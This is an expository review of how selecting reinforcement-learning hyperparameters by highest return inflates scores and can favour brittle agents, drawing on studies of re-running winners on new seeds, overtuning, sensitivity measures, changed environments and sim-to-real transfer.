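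The bound does not apply to population-based training (PBT), because each round of PBT selects among altered descendants of earlier winners. Successive halving also selects in rounds, but the bound still holds there because all survivors come from the original $N$ candidates. When the bottom fifth of a PBT population copies the top fifth, each top agent gains one copy per round on average, so its lineage doubles. If agents with an exploit reliably stay at the top of a population of 80, the exploit can spread from one agent to 16 in about four rounds and to the whole population in about four more.

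The doubling also applies to whole sequences of developments. Over 20 rounds, PBT can multiply the expected share of agents that followed a particular path by up to $2^{20}$, about a million, compared with training the same agents without selection. PBT is therefore far more likely than a single choice among 80 finished agents to reach an exploit through a chain of small steps, each rewarded and each unlikely. Repeated selection also helps remove agents that scored well by luck. A copy inherits an agent's weights and hyperparameters but not the luck in its last ten episodes, so the lineage has to score well again in the next round. This does not remove agents that exploit a flaw in the reward, because they keep scoring well in every round.

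## Experiments that re-run the winning configuration on new seeds

Because of the optimiser's curse, a winning configuration's score should fall on new seeds. The size of the drop depends on how noisy training is and how the search works, so researchers have to measure it by retraining the winning configurations. Eimer and colleagues did this for several search methods, and their experiments remain the most detailed published test in reinforcement learning.

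### Tuning scores and test scores

Their first experiment used two small control tasks. In Acrobot, two linked rods hang from a pivot, and the agent must swing the free end up to a target height. It loses one point per step until it succeeds or the episode stops at 500 steps. The score here is the points lost, so lower is better. A good agent needs 70 to 90 steps, and a score of 500 means the agent never reached the height. In Pendulum, the agent must swing a single rod upright and hold it there. The score adds up penalties for being off vertical, moving and using force. About 150 is good, and an agent that never gets the rod up typically scores over 1,000.

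On Acrobot, the researchers tuned 11 hyperparameters of PPO. On Pendulum, they tuned seven hyperparameters of soft actor-critic (SAC), an algorithm that rewards the agent for keeping its actions varied as well as for doing the task. They compared random search, DEHB and PB2, a form of PBT that picks new hyperparameter values by Bayesian optimisation instead of at random. Each search had a budget of ten full training runs. They scored configurations on one, three, five or ten tuning seeds, then retrained each search's winner on unseen test seeds. Each cell below gives the average score on the tuning seeds, followed by the average on the test seeds:

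| Task | Tuning seeds | DEHB | PB2 | Random search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 1 | 70.6 → 341.3 | 305.3 → 353.7 | 77.8 → 136.8 |
| Acrobot | 3 | 76.2 → 381.1 | 301.2 → 411.3 | 88.2 → 98.8 |
| Acrobot | 5 | 79.3 → 465.1 | 228.5 → 471.8 | 89.2 → 116.8 |
| Acrobot | 10 | 156.0 → 464.8 | 404.9 → 474.4 | 108.3 → 100.1 |
| Pendulum | 1 | 111.5 → 150.5 | 77.8 → 840.7 | 88.6 → 168.3 |
| Pendulum | 3 | 125.0 → 144.8 | 133.3 → 171.0 | 150.7 → 159.0 |
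| Pendulum | 5 | 127.3 → 350.2 | 134.0 → 661.3 | 134.8 → 397.8 |
| Pendulum | 10 | 742.4 → 318.6 | 282.0 → 468.6 | 144.5 → 150.2 |

The paper gives the number of test seeds as ten in its table caption but five in the text. The number affects how precise the test scores are, but gaps of several hundred steps do not depend on it.

With one tuning seed, DEHB's winning configurations took about 71 steps on Acrobot during tuning but 341 on the test seeds. The test averages had a standard deviation of 183 between searches, so some winners still did well and others almost always failed. DEHB had the best tuning score on Acrobot with one, three and five tuning seeds, but random search did far better on the test seeds each time.

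Using more tuning seeds helped only sometimes. Going from one seed to three improved test scores for random search on both tasks and for DEHB and PB2 on Pendulum, but worsened them for DEHB and PB2 on Acrobot. On Pendulum, all three methods did worse with five seeds than with three, with standard deviations above 400. Eimer and colleagues suggest that scoring on many seeds makes the search harder, and DEHB's tuning score of 742 on Pendulum with ten seeds fits that explanation. Random search came closest to what theory predicts. With ten seeds, its tuning and test scores were good and nearly equal on both tasks.

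The second experiment used harder problems: three simulated robots from the Brax simulator (Ant, Halfcheetah and Humanoid) and three games from Procgen, a collection of games with program-generated levels. The researchers tuned PPO on Brax and IDAAC, then one of the leading algorithms for Procgen, on the Procgen games. Each search had a budget of 16 or 64 full runs. They repeated each search three times with five tuning seeds and retested the winners on ten new seeds. Higher scores are better.

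PB2 had the most conspicuous failure, on the Procgen game Bigfish. The text of the paper describes its test score as about five times worse than its tuning score, which matches the 64-run search, where the score fell from 10.5 to 2.1. The 16-run search did worse still, falling from 26.1 to 3.4. Random search failed across all of Brax when it had the larger budget:

| Random search, 64 runs | Tuning seeds | Test seeds |
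|---|---|---|
| Ant | 6,344 | 669 |
| Halfcheetah | 7,891 | 950 |
| Humanoid | 2,932 | 325 |

Random search with only 16 runs had found Ant configurations that averaged 5,165 on test seeds, so the longer search ended with much worse agents.

Many winners did not decline. Across all methods and environments in the paper's Brax and Procgen tables, the test score was lower than the tuning score in 9 of 18 cases with the smaller budget and in 17 of 21 with the larger one. Theory predicts lower test scores, but each score is an average over only three searches, and the cases are not independent.

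### How much of the drop is luck

Luck on the tuning seeds can explain some of these drops. A configuration that solves Acrobot on a third of seeds would average roughly 360 steps, but a search that scores each candidate on one seed can easily pick it after a single success.

Selecting lucky runs cannot explain DEHB's result with five tuning seeds, where the winning configurations averaged 79 steps in tuning and 465 in testing. Even an excellent agent needs about 60 steps, so an average of 79 means that all five tuning runs finished within about 160. The test runs averaged 465 steps and none could exceed 500, so at most about one in ten could have finished that quickly. At that rate, the chance of five such runs in a row is around one in 100,000. A search with a budget of ten full runs tries far too few configurations to make that likely even once, and it happened in repeated searches.

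So something else probably differed between tuning and testing. Eimer and colleagues attribute the gaps to overfitting to the tuning seeds and do not test other causes. DEHB scores many configurations after short trials, which might favour those that learn fast and later collapse. That would not explain random search's drops on Brax, which look just as unlikely to be due to chance, because random search uses only full runs.

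In PB2, as in any form of PBT, the best score belongs to an agent whose ancestors survived many rounds of selection. A single new agent trained with the resulting hyperparameter schedule doesn't go through that selection, so a large drop in score would be unsurprising even if the schedule were good.

These results are a strong reason to retest any winning configuration, but they are weaker evidence about the selection rule because the researchers retrained only the winners. Without test scores for the runners-up, we can't know whether choosing the second-best configuration, or the one whose worst seed scored highest, would have avoided the failures.

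### Why tuning by score still pays

The same paper contains good evidence for tuning by score. With 64 runs, the configurations DEHB selected averaged more on the test seeds than the published Brax settings on all three robots: 4,696 against 3,448 on Ant, 8,039 against 6,904 on Halfcheetah, and 5,205 against 3,235 on Humanoid. On Procgen, DEHB's configurations did better than the hand-tuned settings, whose tuning had used 810 runs, on Bigfish and had lower averages on the other two games, though the differences were small compared with the variation between runs. Since all these comparisons use fresh seeds, inflated tuning scores cannot account for DEHB's advantage.

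Eimer and colleagues also varied one hyperparameter at a time for PPO, SAC and DQN, training five seeds at each value. Nearly every hyperparameter mattered. The worst value performed within one standard deviation of the best in only 7 of 126 cases. But performance mostly declined gradually as a value moved away from the best one, which is evidence against the worry that a search will find a narrow peak where a tiny change to a setting ruins the agent. However, neighbouring learning rates differed by a factor of two or five, so the test would miss any narrower peak.

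Becktepe, Dierkes and colleagues (2024), in *ARLBench*, cite earlier work suggesting that hyperparameter landscapes are less benign in reinforcement learning than in supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. They also provide a public dataset of over 100,000 training runs, covering 256 configurations with ten seeds each for every combination of algorithm and environment. Anyone could use it to choose the configuration with the highest reward on five of the seeds, then compare it with the runners-up on the other five.

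Eimer and colleagues found that the largest variation across seeds was mostly in middling configurations, with less in the best and worst. If that holds generally, a search that gets close to the true best configuration will usually find one that both scores well and is fairly steady across seeds. But an erratic, middling configuration could win before the search gets that far. In their experiments, some of the highest-scoring single seeds came from unstable configurations with low median performance, for example when they varied the learning rate on Humanoid. A search that uses one seed per configuration would keep these configurations.

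### Overtuning

The winning configuration can score lower on test seeds even when the search chose well. In *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025) call the gap between the winner's validation score and its true performance meta-overfitting. They define overtuning as the loss from moving to a configuration that looked better but was truly worse than an earlier incumbent.

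Let $\lambda^*_t$ be the incumbent after $t$ trials, and let $\mathrm{test}(\lambda)$ be a configuration's true error on new data. Overtuning at that point is

$$\mathrm{ot}_t = \mathrm{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t}\ \mathrm{test}(\lambda^*_{t'})$$

It is zero if the current incumbent is truly the best incumbent so far. To compare searches on different problems, Schneider and colleagues divide by the largest true improvement that any incumbent made over the first configuration:

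$$\widetilde{\mathrm{ot}}_t = \frac{\mathrm{ot}_t}{\mathrm{test}(\lambda^*_1) - \min_{t' \le t}\ \mathrm{test}(\lambda^*_{t'})}$$

Suppose the first configuration has a true error of 20 per cent, a later incumbent has 15 per cent, and the search ends on one with 16 per cent. Overtuning is one percentage point and relative overtuning is 0.2, meaning the search lost a fifth of its best improvement. If the search ends at 21 per cent instead, relative overtuning is 1.2. A value above 1 counts as severe and means the researcher would have done better to keep the first configuration.

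The definition carries over to reinforcement learning if we replace true error with true mean return $\mu$ and reverse the order:

$$\mathrm{ot}_t = \max_{t' \le t}\ \mu(\lambda^*_{t'}) - \mu(\lambda^*_t)$$

Measuring overtuning would require retraining every incumbent from the search on many fresh seeds, which the Acrobot and Pendulum experiments did not do. Their large gaps between tuning and test scores show meta-overfitting. Random search on Ant looks more like overtuning because its test result was much worse after 64 runs than after 16, but the two results came from separate searches.

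Schneider and colleagues measured overtuning in supervised learning by re-analysing seven large collections of published hyperparameter searches. About 60 per cent of the searches showed no overtuning. Relative overtuning was below 0.1 in about 70 per cent and severe in about 10 per cent. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches showed some and more than 15 per cent showed severe overtuning.

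These percentages leave out about 38.5 per cent of searches, those in which tuning improved true performance by less than 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1. The ratio is unstable when the improvement is tiny and undefined when there is none. If we count the excluded searches as harmless, severe overtuning occurred in roughly 6 per cent of all searches. But some of the excluded searches may have been harmful. When the first configuration was truly the best incumbent, every later move to a worse one was overtuning, but the ratio is undefined because there was no improvement.

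The researchers also modelled when overtuning occurs, using 14,400 random searches of 500 configurations each. In their fitted model, the odds of overtuning rise as the search gets longer, reach a little over twice their starting level after about 380 configurations, and then level off. Ten times as much data roughly halved the odds, and replacing a single validation split with repeated cross-validation, which averages over many splits, cut them by almost 40 per cent. Bayesian optimisation was slightly more likely than random search to produce some overtuning, but the overtuning was smaller.

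*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) also measured how much selection inflates scores, using 36,000 supervised image and text classifiers. For each model, the researchers repeatedly drew 30 configurations, then chose one by validation accuracy and one by test accuracy. Choosing on the test data significantly inflated the reported accuracy on all five benchmarks, but the effect was often small compared with other sources of noise, such as the data split. The two methods often chose the same configuration, and tuning every model on the test data barely changed how the models ranked.

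Overtuning should also occur in reinforcement learning, because hyperparameter search there also keeps the best of many noisy scores. Adding tuning seeds should reduce it for the same reason that adding validation data does in supervised learning. The percentages from supervised learning are unlikely to carry over, because configurations there are usually scored on the same validation examples and so share much of the noise in their scores. In reinforcement learning, much of the noise comes from what each agent happens to discover while training, and candidates need not share it. This suggests that overtuning is more common in reinforcement learning, but no study there appears to have measured it by this definition.

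### Later re-runs in reinforcement learning

No work from 2025 or 2026 appears to directly replicate the comparison between search methods on tuning and test seeds. In the closest large study, *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) trained 162,864 agents with ten algorithms on 114 datasets. All the agents learned offline, from recorded behaviour rather than by acting in the environment.

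In 92 per cent of 731 combinations of algorithm and dataset, scores varied more between configurations than between seeds, so a higher score early in a search usually reflects a better configuration. Among the top quarter of configurations, the two kinds of variation were about the same size. A single run is therefore poor evidence of which of these is best, although choosing the wrong one matters less because they all perform well. The problem is probably worse for ordinary agents than in these offline learning experiments, because ordinary agents generate their own training data, which adds to the variation between seeds.

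Omi and colleagues also re-ran one configuration from each search on five new seeds, but they chose the one at the 95th percentile instead of the winner. They ranked the algorithms by these re-runs and, separately, by the average score of the top quarter of each original search. The two rankings agreed closely, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.83 on two summary measures, where 1 is perfect agreement. This shows that results from near the top of a large search can hold up on new seeds, but it does not test the usual practice of keeping the top scorer, because neither ranking depends on the single highest score.

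*Transformer-Based Reinforcement Learning for Phase I Dose Allocation* (2026) reports a smaller instance of the same problem in agents that assign doses in simulated early-stage drug trials. With one learning rate, the share of trials in which the agent identified the correct dose ranged from about 0.538 to 0.581 across five seeds. That spread exceeded the test set's sampling error, and neither of the two learning rates compared was clearly better. The paper recommends presenting a sweep as a robustness test instead of reducing it to the one configuration with the highest reward.

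Some researchers now retest the winning configuration on new seeds as part of their method. In *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026), each configuration's tuning score comes from 20 seeds, and the final comparison uses 100 new training runs on three tasks and 50 on a fourth. *Spectral Prioritized Sweeping in Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps tuning and evaluation seeds separate, explicitly to avoid selection bias. If such studies also reported the winners' tuning scores, readers could see how much scores drop on new seeds when researchers take this care.

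### Sensitivity to hyperparameters

New seeds reveal one kind of brittleness. Another is dependence on exact hyperparameter values. Adkins, Bowling and White (2024), in *A Method for Evaluating Hyperparameter Sensitivity in Reinforcement Learning*, measure how much of an algorithm's performance depends on tuning it afresh for each environment. They first rescale the scores in each environment, so that the 5th percentile of all results is 0 and the 95th is 1. With $\Gamma(e,h)$ as the rescaled score of configuration $h$ in environment $e$, and $|E|$ as the number of environments, sensitivity is

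$$\Phi = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\max_h \Gamma(e,h)\;-\;\max_h \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e}\Gamma(e,h)$$

Sensitivity is the average score when each environment gets its own best configuration, minus the best average that any single configuration achieves across all environments. Suppose configuration A scores 1.0 in one environment and 0.2 in another, B scores 0.3 and 0.9, and C scores 0.7 in both. Tuning for each environment selects A in the first and B in the second, for an average of 0.95. The best single configuration is C, which averages 0.7, so the sensitivity is 0.25.

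Adkins and colleagues tested plain PPO and six variants that normalise, or rescale, some quantity during training. Many people expect normalisation to make tuning easier, because it stops the size of the rewards from affecting the size of the updates. The researchers ran each algorithm with 625 configurations of four hyperparameters in five Brax environments, using 200 runs for each combination, or over 4.3 million runs in all. With so many runs, lucky seeds should have little influence on the results.

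No PPO variant clearly raised tuned performance while lowering sensitivity. The three that normalised advantage estimates raised both. The most common of these raised performance more than sensitivity, and the other two did the opposite. A variant that compressed the targets for value estimates lowered performance and may have raised sensitivity slightly. Normalising observations may have reduced sensitivity a little, but the uncertainty was too large to be sure.

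Choosing among these variants by their best tuned score would therefore have picked one that depends more on tuning than plain PPO does. In this case, selecting an algorithm by highest return favoured a kind of brittleness, but it does not follow that an algorithm's best configuration is more fragile than its second best. A configuration can be useless in another environment and still be very reliable in the one it was tuned for.

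The measure also leaves out some failures. Adkins and colleagues discarded configurations in which more than 10 per cent of runs diverged (training broke down numerically), and averaged the others over only the runs that had not diverged. A configuration that diverged in 5 per cent of its runs would therefore receive no penalty for it. They also caution that the results depend on the environments chosen, though the variants kept much the same positions relative to plain PPO when any one environment was dropped.

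They also counted how many hyperparameters need retuning in each environment to keep 95 per cent of the best performance. For some variants, the gains levelled off after three of the four, while for others performance kept rising almost in proportion to the number tuned. Two algorithms with the same sensitivity can thus require very different amounts of tuning. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) cites this study among several reasons to doubt any general ranking of algorithms.

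A later experiment shows that higher performance does not always come with higher sensitivity. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Kleuker, Ponse and colleagues (2026) compared SAC with six variants and with PPO on 14 tasks, in about 27,000 runs. One variant, which learned from longer stretches of stored experience than standard SAC does, had the highest tuned score on the seven tasks with continuous actions, such as setting the force at a robot's joints. It was also less sensitive in relative terms. Using one configuration for all seven tasks lowered its score by 13.8 per cent from the tuned level, compared with 17.5 per cent for standard SAC and 37.9 per cent for PPO.

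Kleuker and colleagues centred the range of configurations on settings tuned for standard SAC, which should have favoured SAC over the variant. This choice may also have put PPO at a disadvantage, so the measured gap between SAC and PPO is less reliable. On the seven tasks with discrete actions, where the agent picks from a fixed list of moves, no variant improved on SAC.

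## Experiments that test tuned agents in changed environments

Retraining on new seeds does not change the environment. In use, a robot's joints wear, a game presents levels the agent has never seen, and a real floor has different friction from the simulated one. To test selection under such a distribution shift, an experiment must rank the same configurations twice, by return in the training environment and by return after the change. If the rankings agree, choosing by training return is a sound rule, even if every agent does worse after the change. If the top configurations lose so much return that others overtake them, the rule favours brittle agents. Most published experiments report only one of these rankings, and many train new agents in the second environment instead of testing the original ones there.

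### Changing the physics of a task

A trained agent can fail after a modest change. *Contextualize Me* (Benjamins, Eimer and colleagues, 2022) trained SAC agents on Pendulum with standard physics, then tested them with one physical property at a time scaled to between 0.1 and 2.2 times its normal value. The agents handled different starting angles and speeds, but did badly at several values of gravity, rod length, maximum speed and the simulator's time step. Some extreme values can make the task impossible for any agent, so not all of the drop in performance reflects brittleness. All the agents shared one set of hyperparameters, so the experiment does not show whether another configuration would have done better.

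Preparing an agent for varied conditions can also lower its return in each of them. The same researchers trained a general agent on 64 pole lengths in CartPole without giving it the length, and trained separate specialists on each length. The specialists scored at least 30 points more on average, and the general agent completed about 40 per cent fewer episodes. A search that scores agents on a single pole length would favour the specialist for that length. Benjamins and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that hyperparameters tuned on one environment will transfer poorly, since the search rewarded only performance there, but they do not test this.

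Some experiments have tested how tuning itself responds when a task's physics varies. *Hyperparameters in Contextual RL are Highly Situational* (Eimer, Benjamins and Lindauer, 2022) used 100 versions of each of three tasks, varying gravity in Pendulum and Lunar Lander and the length of the first rod in Acrobot. The values came from a bell curve around the normal value, with a standard deviation of 10 per cent. The tuning method PB2 adjusted three hyperparameters of DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions, on Pendulum, and six hyperparameters of PPO on the other two tasks. The researchers ran each search twice, with the varying property either hidden from the agent or visible to it, then used the schedules PB2 had found to retrain agents on five new seeds.

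The two searches produced different schedules, and the hyperparameters changed more during training when the agent could see the property. On Pendulum, the final score was −262 with the property visible and −312 with it hidden, where closer to zero is better. On Acrobot, the best seeds scored about −80 with it visible and −185 with it hidden. But with the property visible, most Acrobot seeds failed, and the search found no workable schedule on Lunar Lander. A similar tuning experiment in *Contextualize Me* also found good settings more often when the agent could not see the property.

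So one extra number in the agent's observations may change which settings work and how reliably they work. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence is preliminary, because each search ran only once, on one seed, and two searches on an identical task would also have produced different schedules. The researchers report performance only on the versions of the task used for training. The experiment offers some evidence on whether tuned settings carry over to a slightly different task, but because PB2 always chose by reward, it doesn't show whether another selection rule would have found settings that carry over better.

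### Other games and longer training

A well-known case from 2019 shows how much the best settings can depend on the length of training. Researchers had tuned Rainbow, a successor to DQN, for 200 million frames of Atari play. A newer algorithm, SiMPLe, beat it when training was limited to 400,000 frames, but another team then retuned Rainbow for that limit and overtook SiMPLe. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (Obando-Ceron, Araújo and colleagues, 2024) recounts this episode and tests how general the problem is. The study varied 12 hyperparameters of two agents, one of them the retuned Rainbow, on 26 Atari games with five seeds each. It used both the short training length and one a hundred times longer, for about 108,000 training runs in all.

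To measure consistency, they ranked the values of each hyperparameter by final performance in each setting, with values sharing a rank when their scores overlapped. If a hyperparameter has $m$ candidate values and $r_j(h)$ is the rank of value $h$ in setting $j$, its score is

$$\mathrm{THC} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{h}\frac{\max_j r_j(h)-\min_j r_j(h)}{m-1}$$

A score of zero means the ranking never changes. If three batch sizes rank 1, 2, 3 in one game and 3, 2, 1 in another, two of them move by the maximum and one does not move, so the score is 0.67.

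The best hyperparameter values mostly carried over from one agent to the other, with all scores below 0.5 (lower scores mean more consistency), but mostly did not carry over from the short budget to the long one. One of the two least consistent hyperparameters was a tiny constant in the Adam optimiser that mainly prevents numerical errors. Scores were highest when comparing games, which means the best values carried over least from one game to another. For example, the best batch size for Kangaroo could be among the worst for Gopher.

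The score exaggerates some of these contrasts. Two random rankings of five values would score 0.4 on average, so a figure just under 0.5 is weak evidence that settings carry over between agents. With 26 random rankings the expected score is nearly 1, because the range between a value's best and worst rank never shrinks as games are added. Part of the high score across games therefore comes from the number of games. The reversals between budgets and between particular games do not depend on the score, and they still show that the highest-return setting in one game can be a poor choice in another. Obando-Ceron and colleagues trained new agents for every game, so their results concern the reuse of settings. They did not move trained agents between games or compare rules for choosing settings.

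### One configuration for a whole set of environments

Patterson and colleagues did compare two rules in their benchmark study. The usual rule tunes an algorithm separately for each environment. Their alternative requires one configuration for all of them, and has four steps:

1. Run every configuration in every environment on a few seeds.
2. Convert each score to the share of all recorded scores in that environment that are lower, so that every environment uses a scale from 0 to 1.
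3. Keep the configuration with the highest average across environments.
4. Rerun that configuration on many more seeds.

A score of 0.25 after the second step means the run beat a quarter of the runs by all the algorithms in that environment. The rule still selects by return, but across several tasks.

The researchers tested both rules on six small control tasks, again simulating papers from their large pool of runs. With only three tuning seeds per environment, the shared-configuration rule gave the correct overall order of the four algorithms in all 10,000 simulated papers. This rule averages 18 runs for each configuration, while a search on a single task averages three, so one lucky seed matters less.

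They also measured the bias of each rule for DQN, as

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid E,\theta^*]-\mathbb{E}[G \mid E,\hat\theta]$$

where $G$ is the return in environment $E$, $\theta^*$ is the truly best configuration and $\hat\theta$ is the one that looked best on the tuning seeds. With ten or fewer seeds, per-environment tuning was several times more biased than the shared rule. Although the researchers call this overestimation, the formula measures how much true return the search loses by picking the wrong configuration, which is more relevant to the choice of rule than an inflated score would be.

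For someone who cares about one task, the shared rule is not better just because its bias is smaller. Each rule's loss is measured against the best configuration that rule could have chosen, and the best shared configuration cannot beat the best one for a particular task. In some cases, sharing a configuration lowered performance by almost 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1. DeepQ, a variant of DQN with a different training loss, seemed reliable when tuned for each task, but with one shared configuration it did worse than random play in Lunar Lander and in Cliff World, a navigation task.

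Another experiment comes closer to testing a distribution shift. The researchers tuned on two randomly chosen tasks and evaluated the best configuration on all six. They ran every configuration 100 times during tuning, so random seeds had little effect on which one was chosen. But the ranking of the algorithms still varied widely with the two tasks drawn, and settings chosen on other tasks were likely to make DQN worse than random on Lunar Lander. More seeds would not have fixed this, because the problem was the choice of tuning tasks. The six tasks differ far more from one another than a robot's working conditions usually do, so the result is weak evidence about small shifts.

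### Regularisation and unseen levels

If selecting hyperparameters by training return does favour agents that fail in other environments, one likely reason is that it works against regularisation, the use of techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely. If these techniques raise return on unseen levels but not on the training levels, a search based only on training return will tend to reject them.

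The standard experiment is now several years old. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, built CoinRun, a platform game in which a program generates each level and the agent must reach a coin at the far end. CoinRun later joined the Procgen collection. The researchers trained agents on a fixed number of levels and tested them on new ones. They did the same in a harder variant, CoinRun-Platforms, which has many coins per level. The CoinRun scores are percentages of levels solved, and the Platforms scores are average rewards:

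| Game and network | Training levels | Score on training levels | Score on unseen levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoinRun, small network | 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 |
| | 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 |
| | 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 |
| | Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 |
| CoinRun, deeper network | 100 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| | 500 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| | 4,000 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| | Unlimited | 98.1 | 98.3 |
| CoinRun-Platforms | 100 | 14.0 | 2.2 |
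| | 1,600 | 10.4 | 8.9 |
| | Unlimited | 16.0 | 15.9 |

A high training score can go with either good or bad generalisation, even in two versions of the same game. In CoinRun, agents trained on only 100 levels had the highest training scores but did worst on new levels, so training score would have been the wrong basis for choosing the number of levels. Choosing that way would have worked in CoinRun-Platforms, where agents trained on unlimited levels scored highest on both training and new levels. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a wide range of levels includes easy ones that teach skills useful on the harder ones.

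To test regularisation, the researchers trained the deeper network on 500 levels. They tried penalising large weights (L2 regularisation), switching off random parts of the network during training (dropout), masking random patches of the image, and batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network. All four improved performance on unseen levels.

The unregularised agents already solved 99.2 per cent of their training levels. Regularisation could raise that score by at most 0.8 points, but it could raise the score on unseen levels by almost 20. Someone choosing hyperparameters by training score would therefore have had almost no reason to use it. Dropout agents might also have ranked lower in such a search because they learned slowly. The researchers trained them for 512 million steps instead of 256 million because they took longer to converge. Successive halving, which drops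 the lowest-scoring agents early in training, would be especially likely to discard them.

Cobbe and colleagues presume that this is why regularisation was rare in deep reinforcement learning, where researchers usually trained and tested on the same environment. They also expect well-chosen hyperparameters to speed up training more than they improve generalisation. But they did not run a hyperparameter search, so it is an inference from their results that a search would reject regularised agents.

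Other evidence suggests that choosing by reward does not always select a brittle agent. With 500 levels, the deeper network beat the small one on both training and unseen levels, so choosing by training score would have picked the better network. In *Network Randomization* (2019), standard regularisation made no significant difference when agents trained on a single CoinRun level were tested on new background styles, so a search that rejected regularisation would have done no significant harm there. *Common Benchmarks Undervalue the Generalization Power of Programmatic Policies* (2025) describes a search on Karel, a set of small grid-world tasks, that chose PPO's settings by average training return over three seeds. Four configurations that the search passed over also generalised perfectly on four of the five tasks, so selecting by return could hardly have done much harm on those tasks.

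### The entropy coefficient and the discount factor

In CoinRun, raising the weight on PPO's entropy bonus above 0.01 improved performance on unseen levels more than any of the four regularisation techniques. Replacing some of the agent's actions with random ones helped about as much. Both changes slowed training, and the researchers again doubled its length. A search that compared configurations after 256 million steps could easily have selected the lower weight.

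There is also a theoretical reason to expect entropy to help. Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, study agents that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t r_t+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy's choice of action in state $s_t$, and $\alpha$ is the entropy coefficient. They prove that such agents also maximise a lower bound on their return under the worst of a certain set of disturbances to the reward or the environment.

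A one-step example shows the trade-off between robustness and ordinary return. Two actions give rewards of 1.0 and 0.8, and an adversary can subtract $d_1$ and $d_2$ from these rewards, provided that $e^{d_1}$ and $e^{d_2}$ average at most 1. The adversary can therefore lower one reward only by raising the other. An agent that chooses each action with equal probability averages 0.9, and no permitted change reduces that average. An agent that always takes the first action gets 1.0 without the adversary, so selecting by ordinary return favors it, but the adversary can reduce its return to about 0.31.

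The proof covers only some disturbances, and Eysenbach and Levine do not claim that entropy is the best route to robustness. Selecting by return also does not always favor a lower entropy coefficient. If extra exploration helps agents discover a better strategy within the budget, a higher coefficient will also produce a higher training return.

The discount factor offers a cleaner case. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, consider an agent that estimates how its environment works from data and then plans within that estimated model. The designer cares about return under a discount factor $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$, but the agent may plan with a smaller $\gamma$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the return lost relative to perfect planning is at most

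$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $n$ is the number of samples for each state-action pair, $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions, and $|\Pi_\gamma|$ is the number of policies that could be optimal under $\gamma$. The first term is the loss from planning over a shorter horizon, and it is zero when $\gamma=\gamma_{\text{eval}}$. The second is the loss from planning with an inaccurate model, and it grows with $\gamma$. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ by 100. With little data, a shorter horizon can therefore give a better policy in the real environment.

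Inside the estimated model, however, planning with $\gamma_{\text{eval}}$ gives the highest return by definition. A researcher who scored discount factors there would always reject the shorter horizon, even if it worked much better in the real environment. This mistake comes from where the researcher measures return, and selecting by highest return is harmless if return is measured in the real environment.

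A shorter horizon is not always safer. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that lowering the discount factor, exploring more and using simpler policies each help up to a point and then hurt. In the experiments of *POMRL* (2022), the best discount factor rose as the agent gathered more data. *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning* (Amit, Meir and Ciosek, 2020) extends the idea to agents that learn values directly instead of planning. It shows that for several such methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding an explicit regularisation penalty, and that the benefit depends strongly on the amount and kind of data.

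### From one simulator to another, or to a real robot

Robotics researchers have a name for the same problem in simulators. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, describe simulation optimisation bias, in which training exploits a simulator's errors and the resulting behaviour may damage the real robot. If $\hat J_n(\theta)$ is the average return of policy $\theta$ over $n$ randomly drawn versions of the simulator, and $J(\theta)$ is its return in a single draw, the bias is

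$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_\theta \hat J_n(\theta)\Big]-\max_\theta\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta)\big]\;\ge\;0$$

This is another case of the optimiser's curse, caused by simulator errors instead of lucky seeds. Testing with new seeds will not reveal these errors because every run shares them. For example, if simulated floors have too much grip, every run may reward a gait that slips on real floors.

The bias arises while training adjusts a policy's weights, before anyone compares configurations. Choosing the configuration with the highest simulated return selects on the same errors again, which could increase the bias, but the experiments do not separate the two effects. Muratore and colleagues propose an algorithm that randomises the simulator's physics during training and stops only when its estimate of the bias is low enough. Policies trained this way worked on the real hardware of two control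 systems without further training.

*Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), a review, traces the idea of training for reliability across many simulations to the 1990s, when Nick Jakobi argued that controllers that perform reliably in suitably noisy simulations will transfer to reality, no matter how inaccurate the simulations are. More recently, *Data-efficient Domain Randomization with Bayesian Optimization* (2020) chooses how to randomise the simulator based on the return on the real system, and *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tunes extra reward terms based on scores from simulators with altered physics.

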